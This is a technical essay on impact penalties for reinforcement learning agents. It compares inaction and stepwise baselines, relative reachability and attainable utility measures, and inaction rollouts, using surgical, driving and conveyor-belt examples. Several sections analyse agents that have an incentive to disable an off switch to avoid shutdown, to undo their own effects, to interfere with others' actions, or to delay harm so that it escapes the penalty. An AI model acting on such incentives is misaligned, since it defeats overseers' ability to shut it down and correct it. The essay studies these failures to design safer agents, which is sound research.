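# Inaction rollouts and future-task baselines: can an impact penalty let an agent finish what it has started?

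## Penalties for side effects and the world in which the agent does nothing

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from a reinforcement learning agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to behave. The unnecessary changes are called side effects, and measuring them requires specifying what the world would otherwise have been like. Most proposals use a world in which the agent does nothing, and this choice causes much of the difficulty in the field.

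*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. With a general penalty on change, they would not need such a list.

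### The agent's reward and the penalty

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of decisions made one step at a time. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the robot and the box and whether the vase is whole. An action $a$ is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving one square to the left. One action, the noop, is to do nothing. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. After each action the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. Later rewards count for less, because a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward.

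Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box, the straight path through the vase takes four steps, the detour takes six, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight path is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ and the detour $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$, so the robot will break the vase to gain 0.125.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the remedy as a new total reward for each time step $t$:

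$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two as a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward. In the example, the detour scores higher only if the discounted penalty for breaking the vase is more than 0.125.

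Designers subtract a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible acts because some tasks require such acts. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule against ever putting the starting state out of reach would prevent it from making one, however much the designers wanted it. With a penalty, the agent will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break the vase just to save a few steps.

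Designers can combine any baseline with any deviation measure, which lets them trace a bad incentive to one or the other. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also separate the baseline from the measure and report that this decomposition covers most proposals in the literature.

### Measuring from the starting state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. It works well enough in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it. Elsewhere, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands would add to the penalty.

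Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant to isolate the problem. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a diner eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, it gains nothing by touching the dish. If the penalty counts possibilities lost relative to the starting state, the agent incurs it when the diner eats the sushi, and can avoid it by pushing the dish off the belt.

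This is interference: the agent prevents an event it did not cause in order to keep its penalty low. Two years later Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the notion an exact definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary term (the penalty, or whatever reward the designers have added to discourage side effects). Let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy, such as always taking the noop, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected discounted total of the auxiliary term when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from the start. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ has

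$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should have no incentive to leave the default course, but in the restaurant it has an incentive to take away the diner's lunch.

### Measuring from a world without the agent

To remove the incentive, the baseline has to include the lunch. The idea for such a baseline was already available from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, who compared the actual world with one in which the AI never comes on at all. They imagine the activation signal travelling along a wire. Call it event $X$ if the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ if something blocks it. Probabilities conditional on $\neg X$ make sense only if $\neg X$ could happen, so the wire runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The AI then maximises

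$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is its ordinary goal, $R$ measures how far the world given $X$ differs from the world given $\neg X$, and $\mu$ plays the part of $\beta$.

Physically, of course, the two worlds differ in the position of practically every particle, and the differences compound over time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose describing each world $w$ by a long list $V_w$ of coarse facts: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. One version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability that the AI's activation makes to any such list:

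$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of these facts. Using probabilities also avoids penalizing accidents that nobody could foresee. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a very close election, the outcome is important, but making the breakfast should not count as high impact.

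They acknowledged that the weak point is the penalty weight, $\mu$. One could start with a very large value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But a million harmless reductions might come before a single one that takes the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. And if people can see that the AI has acted at all, that knowledge alone may change so much that no value of $\mu$ is safe. Researchers are still working on how to set the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

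Later work mostly uses a version that is easier to compute. It replaces the world where the AI is never switched on with the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen the noop at every step since the beginning, written $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$. This is the initial inaction baseline. It differs slightly from the original because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an idle agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. Krakovna and colleagues remove this difference in gridworlds by assuming that a noop has the same effect as the agent being off for that time step. Outside toy environments, "doing nothing" has no such simple definition, and on the podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna named this as one of the obstacles to realistic use.

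The new baseline settles the sushi case. If the agent had done nothing, the diner would have eaten the dish, so the diner eating it is not a deviation from the baseline, but the agent pushing it off the belt is. The baseline only describes what happens by default. Krakovna and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper that it need not be a safe course of action or a good strategy; if the default outcome is bad, the agent did not cause it, so it does not count as the agent's side effect.

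Penalizing an agent for differences from the world in which it does nothing can backfire when its task is to prevent what would happen in that world. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the designers reward the agent for taking it off. Once the agent does so, the vase is whole, but in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, it ends up broken. The agent can be penalized for this difference at every remaining step. It has already collected its reward, so it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which ends the penalty.

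Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes its own earlier effects to return to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues trace it to the way people write rewards. Designers reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but cannot also reward every consequence that made the task worth doing. The penalty still applies to those consequences. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, worry that the damage could be worse over longer spans, since other people may have made decisions that rely on a change the agent now reverses. According to the Future of Life Institute, an agent with no penalty would behave correctly in both conveyor belt tests, so any failure there comes from the penalty itself. Turner and colleagues responded with the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts the comparison at the agent's latest action.

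### Turning the difference into a number

Whatever the baseline, the penalty still needs a deviation measure. A natural starting point is reachability, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. This $R$ is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state the agent can reach with certainty in three steps has reachability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving that any policy achieves.

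One could penalise the agent by $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once any irreversible act has put the baseline out of reach, this penalty sits at its maximum of 1. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced to repair this, starts from the loss of reachability for each single state $y$:

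$$L(y) = \max\left(R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y),\, 0\right)$$

It then averages these losses over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} L(y)$$

If we ignore where the robot stands, a room with two vases that it can break but not mend has four states, all reachable while both vases are whole. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, but each breakage adds less than the one before. In a room with ten or more vases, the tenth breakage would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about reaching them, which could partly correct this.

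Attainable utility looks beyond single states to goals in general. The designers choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which might stand for arranging flowers in the vase or keeping the floor dry, and for each of them $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued that goal alone. The measure is the average change:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t) \right|$$

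Turner and colleagues define the penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) on actions. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the value, for auxiliary reward $R_i$, of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let $\varnothing$ be the noop. The penalty is $\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|$, divided by a scaling term so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. They reason that designers often get the reward wrong and correct it later. An agent that has kept its ability to pursue many goals has probably also kept its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not among the auxiliary rewards.

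Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It uses a truncated difference, $\max(z, 0)$, which counts only losses relative to the baseline, while attainable utility uses the absolute difference, $|z|$, which also counts gains. Either measure can use either difference without other changes.

To defend penalising an agent for becoming more capable, Turner and colleagues describe one that would be shut down if it did nothing. By hiding in the factory, it stays active and can pursue every auxiliary goal better than the baseline agent, which is off. An absolute difference penalises this heavily, while a truncated difference does not penalise it at all. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that an absolute difference can also hinder changes people want.

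The rescued vase is such a change. The initial inaction baseline makes offsetting possible, but whether the agent gains by it depends on the deviation measure. An absolute difference penalizes the rescue because a whole vase opens possibilities that are closed in the baseline, where the vase is broken. Truncation with $\gamma_r = 1$ gives no penalty to offset, since the agent could still break the vase and so has lost no options. Discounting brings back a small penalty because the broken-vase states are now a few steps further away than in the baseline, as Krakovna explained on AXRP.

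All these calculations treat the noop as a harmless point of comparison. Amodei and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that stopping suddenly may not be passive at all, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Two later proposals are relevant to such tasks. The inaction rollout projects both acting and stopping into the future, and the future-task reward gives the agent reward for remaining able to do what people may ask of it next. Can either let an agent finish what it has started without letting it cause delayed or hidden damage for little penalty?

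## Tasks that cannot safely be stopped halfway (2018)

Surgery is like carrying the heavy box. A surgeon can decline to operate, but once the patient has been cut open, stopping is often the worst choice. Impact penalties that use the noop as a baseline go wrong on such tasks. We call this the continuation problem, and it takes three forms: stopping may itself do damage, the damage from stopping may hide other damage, or being switched off may make the task impossible, so that the agent can finish only by avoiding shutdown.

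### When stopping does the damage

Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient in five actions. Before the first action, the patient is ill but stable. If the robot stops after any of the first four actions, the patient dies at the next time step. After the fifth, the patient is well. For simplicity, nobody can take over from the robot, and it cannot close the wound early.

Doing nothing is dangerous here only once the operation has begun. If the robot never starts, the patient stays ill but stable, so the initial inaction baseline contains no death, but if it makes the first cut and then stops, the patient dies. If the designers judge each action by what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards, the first cut counts as fatal, even if the robot is certain to take the other four actions. Lindner and colleagues describe the same fault in an agent that can jump but cannot plan its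 landing, because the prediction assumes it does nothing after leaving the ground.

Doing nothing from the start is not always safe either. A cleaning robot can usually stop without harm, but Lindner and colleagues also consider an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Its first noop probably leads to a crash, so even the initial inaction baseline includes a crash. They conclude that researchers must find safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control before impact penalties can be used there.

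### When a crash makes the coffee free

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that a dangerous noop can also make the penalty too lenient. In their example, an agent is driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at any point causes a crash. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with a noop, so the comparison state is a wrecked car. If the agent spills coffee in the car while steering, the penalty compares an intact car with coffee on the seats to a wrecked one, and the agent is not penalized for the spill.

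Relative reachability shows how this happens. Ignore the car's position, set $\gamma_r = 1$, and suppose that a crash follows the noop at once, that it also spills the coffee, and that the agent can undo neither. There are then three states: a whole car with a full cup, a whole car with an empty cup, and a wreck with an empty cup. A careful driver can still reach all three. A driver who has spilt the coffee can reach two, and from the wreck only the wreck is reachable. The penalty for each way of driving, before multiplying by $\beta$, is:

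| Default action and type of difference | Careful steering | Steering and spilling |
|---|---|---|
| Noop (crash), truncated difference | 0 | 0 |
| Noop (crash), absolute difference | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Following the road, either difference | 0 | 1/3 |

With a truncated difference, the spill adds nothing to the penalty, so raising $\beta$ doesn't help. An absolute difference is worse because it penalizes the agent for keeping open two possibilities that the crash would have closed. Spilling the coffee closes one of them and so halves the penalty.

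The operation has the same gap. From the second action onward, the patient is dead in the stepwise baseline, so the robot could injure a healthy organ without increasing a penalty that counts only losses. This is more worrying than too large a penalty on the first cut, which at worst leaves the task undone.

### When finishing means staying on

People want an agent to carry on when it is partway through a drive or a surgical operation, but they want it to stop when they reach for the off switch, even though this leaves its task unfinished. An agent that has not yet reached its goal can collect its reward only if it stays on, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues built a small gridworld to test whether an agent does this.

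Designers who try to protect ongoing tasks can easily strengthen an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. They might drop the noop and compare each outcome with the world as it is now, so that hitting a pedestrian counts as a far bigger change than braking. But the agent is switched on now, and if it lets people shut it down, it loses nearly everything it could have done by staying on, so it is penalized for cooperating. Lindner and colleagues find a similar incentive when designers reward an agent in every state where its task remains complete, because the agent keeps earning reward only while it is running. Some later work does not rely on impact penalties. For example, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* trains simple agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length.

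### The demand that plans be safe to interrupt

In 2018 Alexander Turner, later first author on the AUP paper, listed properties that a good impact measure should have. One, which he called "shutdown-safe", was that the measure should penalize plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through.

Turner gave two reasons against plans that are low-impact only when completed. People may want to shut the agent down, and they will find that hard if it is partway through such a plan. The plan is also more likely to go badly wrong if a single step doesn't turn out as expected. His example was juggling bombs, which he did not want a measure to treat as low-impact just because the juggler is good.

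Elsewhere on the same list, he identified a drawback of this idea. He thought a measure would be too restrictive if it penalized every movement of a car separately from the rest of the plan, and he asked how an agent could then ever build a self-driving car to take someone to work.

One reader doubted that anybody could make the properties precise enough to check. Turner replied that shutdown-safety should be obvious from a measure's design. The same reader objected that nothing on the list required the AI to be useful. Suppose the most an agent can gain is 1, doing nothing gains it 0, and the penalty is 2 for everything except doing nothing. The agent will do nothing, so it will never leave a dangerous plan unfinished.

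Turner answered that AUP rules out certain methods of reaching a goal, and stops the agent from reaching it only if no low-impact method exists. That is a fair reply for most tasks, but the five-action operation is a counterexample to any strictly shutdown-safe measure, because the only route to a cure passes through four states in which stopping is fatal.

Another exchange concerned a system whose plan for cooling a data centre would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere. The system could cheaply build machines to bring the level back to normal, and a critic thought it should. Turner found this more reasonable than other kinds of offsetting, provided that nothing went wrong with the machines. Requiring that the agent be safe to interrupt is useful here, because it means the agent should have the machines working before it starts the cooling. The surgical robot cannot reorder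 its work in this way, since its fifth action has to come after its first.

Turner wanted each part of a plan to be low-impact, as well as the whole. His critic replied that a good measure also has to handle worlds where no such plan is available. In 2020 Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed using his list to grade impact measures, but the disagreement doesn't depend on the list.

### What to charge for an unfinished plan

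The best argument for penalizing dangerous halfway points is that designers add an impact penalty because they suspect a mistake in the reward or in the agent's model of the world. A measure that gives an agent credit for finishing relies on the agent's own prediction that it will finish, so an overconfident agent will start juggling. A penalty also doesn't forbid the operation, since a large enough reward can still outweigh it, as with the eggs in the omelette. Where there are several ways to do a task, the penalty favours the one with safe stopping points.

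Against this, the agent pays for a death that never happens, and this distorts the choice of penalty weight. Let $G$ be the discounted reward for curing the patient and $D$ the deviation that corresponds to the patient's death. If the first cut incurs the full penalty, the robot begins only if

$$G > \beta D$$

But with $\beta$ that low, the agent would also cause a real death in another task that offered the same reward, if it had no way to earn that reward with a smaller penalty. No single value of $\beta$ allows the operation and deters the killing, because the penalty is the same for both.

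A natural compromise is to multiply $D$ by the probability of an interruption. If the power fails in one operation in ten thousand, the penalty for starting becomes $D/10{,}000$, and the robot can do its work. This handles accidents reasonably well if the estimate is good, but it handles deliberate shutdown badly because the robot can reduce its penalty by making interruptions less likely, for example by disabling its off switch.

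The argument depends largely on how far designers can trust the agent's predictions. Applying the full penalty for a death seems excessive for a surgical robot with a long record of completed operations, but much easier to defend for a new and very capable system whose plans nobody can check.

### Looking for a better default

A more sensible default than the noop might remove the problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the car could follow the road by default. The last row of the table shows that careful steering then incurs no penalty, while spilling the coffee incurs a penalty of 1/3 whichever difference the designers use.

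However, they acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. Following the road is no help to a surgeon, and the right default for the robot with the box is to put the box down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki article *Low impact* describes a harder case, in which an AI has to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, which may require a lot of action. If designers have to specify the safe course for every such situation, they do much of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save them.

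Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a safe policy for each task, but warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. The stepwise baseline makes it even harder, because the comparison restarts from every state the agent visits. The policy therefore has to be safe when started from any of them, including states that no expert foresaw.

Handing control to a person seems more general, but it requires someone who is ready to take over, and the agent has to predict what that person would do. If the person would probably crash, the baseline again contains a crash, and the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

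Stopping safely is more promising. *Low impact* describes "abortable" plans, which an agent designs so that people can call them off midway. For example, an AI that paints a car pink with self-replicating nanomachines would give them all a quiet self-destruct button. The part already carried out, together with the abort, should then have minimal impact. This is a weaker requirement than Turner's, because it allows some further action after the order to stop. A car can pull over, and a real surgical team can often close the wound. Abortable plans meet his concern about people wanting to shut the agent down, but they do much less for his concern about plans going wrong, since an agent that has lost power cannot take any further action.

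Designers could also try to learn the default. One suggestion from 2020 was to train a deliberately "dumber" policy and use it as the baseline, so that the comparison reflects what normally happens. The agent would then not be penalized for any damage that the dumber policy also does. For example, if that policy drives adequately but tends to spill coffee, the agent could spill coffee without penalty.

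Lindner and colleagues propose keeping inaction as the baseline but predicting an action's effects by assuming that the agent then continues with, for instance, its current policy. The prediction after the surgeon's first cut would include the other four actions, so the operation would no longer look fatal. But the baseline on the winding road would still be a crash, so spilling the coffee would still go unpenalized. A skilled bomb juggler would also count as low-impact again.

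Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and neutral about values. She suggested putting information about human preferences into the way the measure represents the world, or into the weights on different options. If that information goes into the baseline instead, so that the baseline describes what ought to happen rather than what happens by default, the measure can penalize an agent for failing to prevent harm it had no part in.

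For the surgical robot, the appropriate default changes during the task. Before the first cut, doing nothing leaves the patient no worse off than if the robot had never been there. After the first cut, doing nothing kills him. A sensible default would be to leave the patient alone until the operation begins and then to finish it, but to specify that, the designers have to tell the agent what an operation is.

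## Comparing each action with stopping, and projecting both forward (2018–2019)

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for offsetting, but on its own it misses damage that takes time to appear, so in 2018 and 2019 researchers combined it with a simulation of the future.

### Paying for each action once

Krakovna and colleagues write the stepwise baseline as $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, where the superscript is the time step from which the agent does nothing. The baseline keeps everything the agent did before its last action and replaces only that action with doing nothing.

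Suppose the vase on the conveyor belt would break at step 5 of a 20-step episode if the agent did not rescue it. If only the condition of the vase matters, there are two states, whole and broken. Both are reachable while the vase is whole, but only the broken state is reachable once it breaks, so the absolute difference in relative reachability is 1/2. With the initial inaction baseline, an agent that rescues the vase incurs this penalty at every step from 5 to 20, for a total of 8 before discounting, and can end it by letting the vase break. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for standing still once it has put the vase on the floor, because the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline.

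According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. For the starting state, the assumption is that things are already well arranged. For the initial inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way, including other people's actions, will arrange them. For the stepwise baseline, it is that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. If the agent moves a chair and someone rearranges the table around it, the next stepwise baseline includes the new arrangement, so the agent has no reason to restore the old one.

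### Harm that arrives after the comparison

Now suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later. The penalty for this action compares a whole vase on the belt with a whole vase on the shelf, so it includes nothing for damage. When the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had chosen the noop at that step. The baseline therefore also contains a broken vase, and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

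Reachability and attainable utility already look ahead, but they measure what the agent could achieve from a state if it behaved as well as possible. They therefore give no immediate penalty for damage that the agent could still prevent but may not. While the vase is on the belt, the agent could still pick it up, so a whole vase remains reachable. If the agent had instead dropped the vase from a tower with no way to catch it, a whole vase would immediately become unreachable and the penalty would apply.

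An inaction rollout closes this gap by predicting what happens if the agent does nothing more. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start from the state $s_t$ that the action produced, and simulate the agent taking only noops from there.
2. Start from the stepwise baseline $s'_t$, in which the agent did not take the action, and simulate only noops from there as well.
3. Compare the two simulated futures, either at one chosen step or at every step.

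In the first future the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, while in the second it stays on the shelf. The agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt, even though the vase is still whole.

In a deterministic world, the second future is what the agent would have predicted one step earlier if it had planned to stop then. The penalty for an action therefore measures how much the action changes the forecast of what happens if the agent stops. When the vase breaks, that forecast doesn't change, so the break adds no further penalty.

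### Turner's first version

Turner proposed this kind of comparison in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced AUP. His example is a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares doing nothing for three time steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. For the walk, the agent has already opened the door in both futures, and the penalty compares doing nothing for two steps with walking and then doing nothing for one. For sitting down, the agent has opened the door and crossed the room in both futures, which differ only in whether it then sits or does nothing.

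At the end of each future, the agent calculates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal from there. Turner chose the end of the plan so that the measurement would include delayed effects, but some effects, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, fade before then. He therefore suggested also measuring the change immediately after the action and using the larger of the two results.

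The total penalty for a plan is a sum of absolute values, so no later action can reduce it. This prevents offsetting, but it also means that the agent can't remove a penalty by undoing what it did. An agent that puts a vase on the belt and takes it off in time is still penalized for the predicted breakage, and with an absolute difference it is penalized again for the retrieval. The same problem arises when the agent opens a door on its way out and should close it afterwards. Cancelling the first penalty would bring offsetting back, since an agent that rescued a vase could then cancel the penalty for the rescue by returning the vase to the belt.

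Turner's agent plans within a fixed period called an epoch, which he suggests making very long, perhaps a hundred years. Near the end of the epoch, less time is left to simulate, so the long-term comparison includes fewer delayed effects. He listed this among the proposal's flaws and asked to what extent agents would delay harmful actions to exploit it. In one of his gridworlds, an agent that has to cross a dog's path waits until near the end of its plan, when the penalty no longer includes a long wait in the dog's way.

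### The cost of disabling an off switch

In the 2019 AUP paper, Turner and colleagues used a simpler penalty that compares the value of acting with the value of doing nothing for one step. An agent can estimate these values by Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience and needs no model of the environment. But Q-learning cannot compare the results of waiting for several steps. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an agent that people are about to switch off.

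The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps. There is one auxiliary reward, worth 1 for every step the agent is on. If it disables the switch immediately, it can collect

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The paper gives the value of doing nothing at the first step as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference, and so the penalty for disabling the switch, is

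$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

On the usual definition of these values, the difference is actually 0, since the agent is still on during the first step and can disable the switch at the second. In either case, the penalty is too small because $Q(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of one noop followed by the best possible behaviour. For a goal that rewards staying on, that behaviour is to disable the switch one step later, so the supposedly passive alternative also avoids shutdown.

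With a rollout, the agent does nothing long enough for the shutdown to take effect in one of the two futures. The agent can collect nothing more in that future, but it can still collect $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the other. At the paper's value of $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalty rises from 1 to about 250.

These figures are before scaling. The paper divides the penalty by the total auxiliary value the agent could attain after a noop, about 249 here, and multiplies the result by a weight of 0.67 by default. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 without a rollout and 0.67 with one. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, but this ends the episode and all further auxiliary reward, which adds another penalty of 0.67 and leaves 0.33, ignoring discounting. Disabling the switch to reach the goal is therefore worthwhile only without a rollout.

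In the experiments, the agents that used rollouts simulated noops up to time step 9 and compared the values there. Turner and colleagues report that the exact length made little difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events. This condition is easy to meet in a small gridworld, where those events are only a few steps away, but a designer who does not know when the damage will occur cannot tell whether a rollout is long enough.

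### Adding up every future step

Krakovna and colleagues removed the need to pick a single step. In the 2019 version of their paper, they define the rollout value of a state as

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(s \text{ after } k \text{ noops})$$

$V$ can be the reachability of a state or the attainable value of an auxiliary reward. The rollout value is a weighted average of $V$ over the simulated future, with less weight on later steps. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is a weighted sum of the differences $RV(s'_t) - RV(s_t)$ across states or auxiliary rewards, with each difference truncated or taken in absolute value as before.

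To avoid simulating an endless future from every state, one can separate the first term from the rest. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ after one noop, then in a deterministic environment

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$$

The recursion printed in the paper also multiplies the second term by $1-\gamma$, which does not match the definition. In a world where nothing changes by itself, $I(s) = s$, so the rollout value should equal $V(s)$. The formula above gives that result, but the printed one does not.

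The vase on the belt shows how the sum works. Let $V$ be 1 while an intact vase is still reachable and 0 afterwards, and suppose the vase will break $n$ steps after the agent puts it on the belt. Then

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = 1 - \gamma^n$$

If the agent leaves the vase on the shelf, $V$ is always 1 and so is the rollout value. The penalty, before weighting, is the difference:

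$$1 - (1 - \gamma^n) = \gamma^n$$

Working backwards through the recursion gives the same answer. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the rollout value is 0 when the vase breaks, 0.05 one step earlier, and $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$ two steps earlier. The penalty for $n = 2$ is therefore 0.9025.

| Steps until the vase breaks | No rollout | Comparison after 9 noops | Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.996 |
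|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.67 |

A comparison at a single step $k$ applies the full penalty if the vase breaks by then and no penalty if it breaks later. The discounted sum has no cutoff, but it penalizes later damage less. Suppose the agent gains 0.1 by putting the vase on the belt, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent will do so if the vase takes at least 45 steps to break, and with $\gamma = 0.996$, if it takes at least 575.

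The discount makes the penalty smaller the later the vase breaks, but the vase's owner may care just as much about a breakage in a hundred steps as about one in two. It also gives an agent with a choice of belts a reason to use the slower one, even if the vase breaks on both. One can defend the discount on the ground that the agent discounts its rewards in the same way. If the agent received the penalty when the vase broke instead of when the agent acted, the penalty would also be multiplied by $\gamma^n$ at the moment of decision.

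Designers could use a different $\gamma$ in the rollout than in the task, including one very close to 1. This raises the penalty for delayed damage but lowers it for temporary damage. If an action immediately reduces $V$ from 1 to 0 for ten steps, the penalty is $1-\gamma^{10}$, which is 0.40 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.04 at $\gamma = 0.996$.

The formula can also miss effects because it adds up each future before comparing the totals, which lets a loss at one time cancel a gain at another. At $\gamma = 0.95$, losing access to something for 13 or 14 steps and then having more of it forever can give a difference close to zero. Taking the absolute value of the difference doesn't prevent this, because the loss and gain have already cancelled.

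### The first cut with a rollout

The rollout penalizes the agent for starting a process that ends badly if the agent then stops. Designers want this penalty for the vase on the belt, but it also applies to the surgical robot's first cut, because stopping after that cut would end badly too.

Take the five-action operation again, and let $V$ be 1 if the robot can still keep the patient alive and 0 if it cannot. After the first cut, the robot could go on to finish the operation, so $V$ is still 1. In the rollout, the robot stops and the patient dies at the next step, so the rollout value is only $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalties are:

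| Action | Truncated, no rollout | Truncated, with rollout | Absolute, no rollout | Absolute, with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Each of the next three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Final action, which cures the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty for killing the patient outright would be 1, only slightly more than for the first cut, so it is again hard to find a penalty weight that prevents the killing and allows the cut. With a truncated difference and no rollout, the robot could operate without any penalty. The rollout accounts for delayed effects by assuming that the agent stops, and that assumption creates the continuation problem here.

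Turner considered this assumption an advantage. He argued that shutting the agent down should not cause more impact than its allowance permits, because the penalty already covers the case where the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time. But he also recorded a reader's open question about whether another formulation could allow plans that are low-impact only when completed, while keeping the agent safe to interrupt.

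The rollout doesn't help on the winding road either. If the agent steers carefully and then does nothing, the car crashes one step later, and in the stepwise baseline it has already crashed. Apart from the first moment, the car is wrecked in both futures, and a truncated difference still gives no penalty for spilling the coffee. Designers could replace the baseline action with following the road, but the rest of the simulated future would have to follow the road too. If the rollout continued with noops instead, the penalty for the spill at $\gamma = 0.95$ would be about 0.017, compared with 1/3 if the car followed the road throughout.

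### What the agent must be able to predict

An agent cannot observe either rollout, since it does not stop after every action, so it needs a model of the environment to predict them. Turner and colleagues gave the agents that used rollouts perfect models. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to find the results of noops and left methods that don't need a model to future work. The recursive version also requires that each state has only one possible successor after a noop. In a random environment, the agent would have to average over the possible successors.

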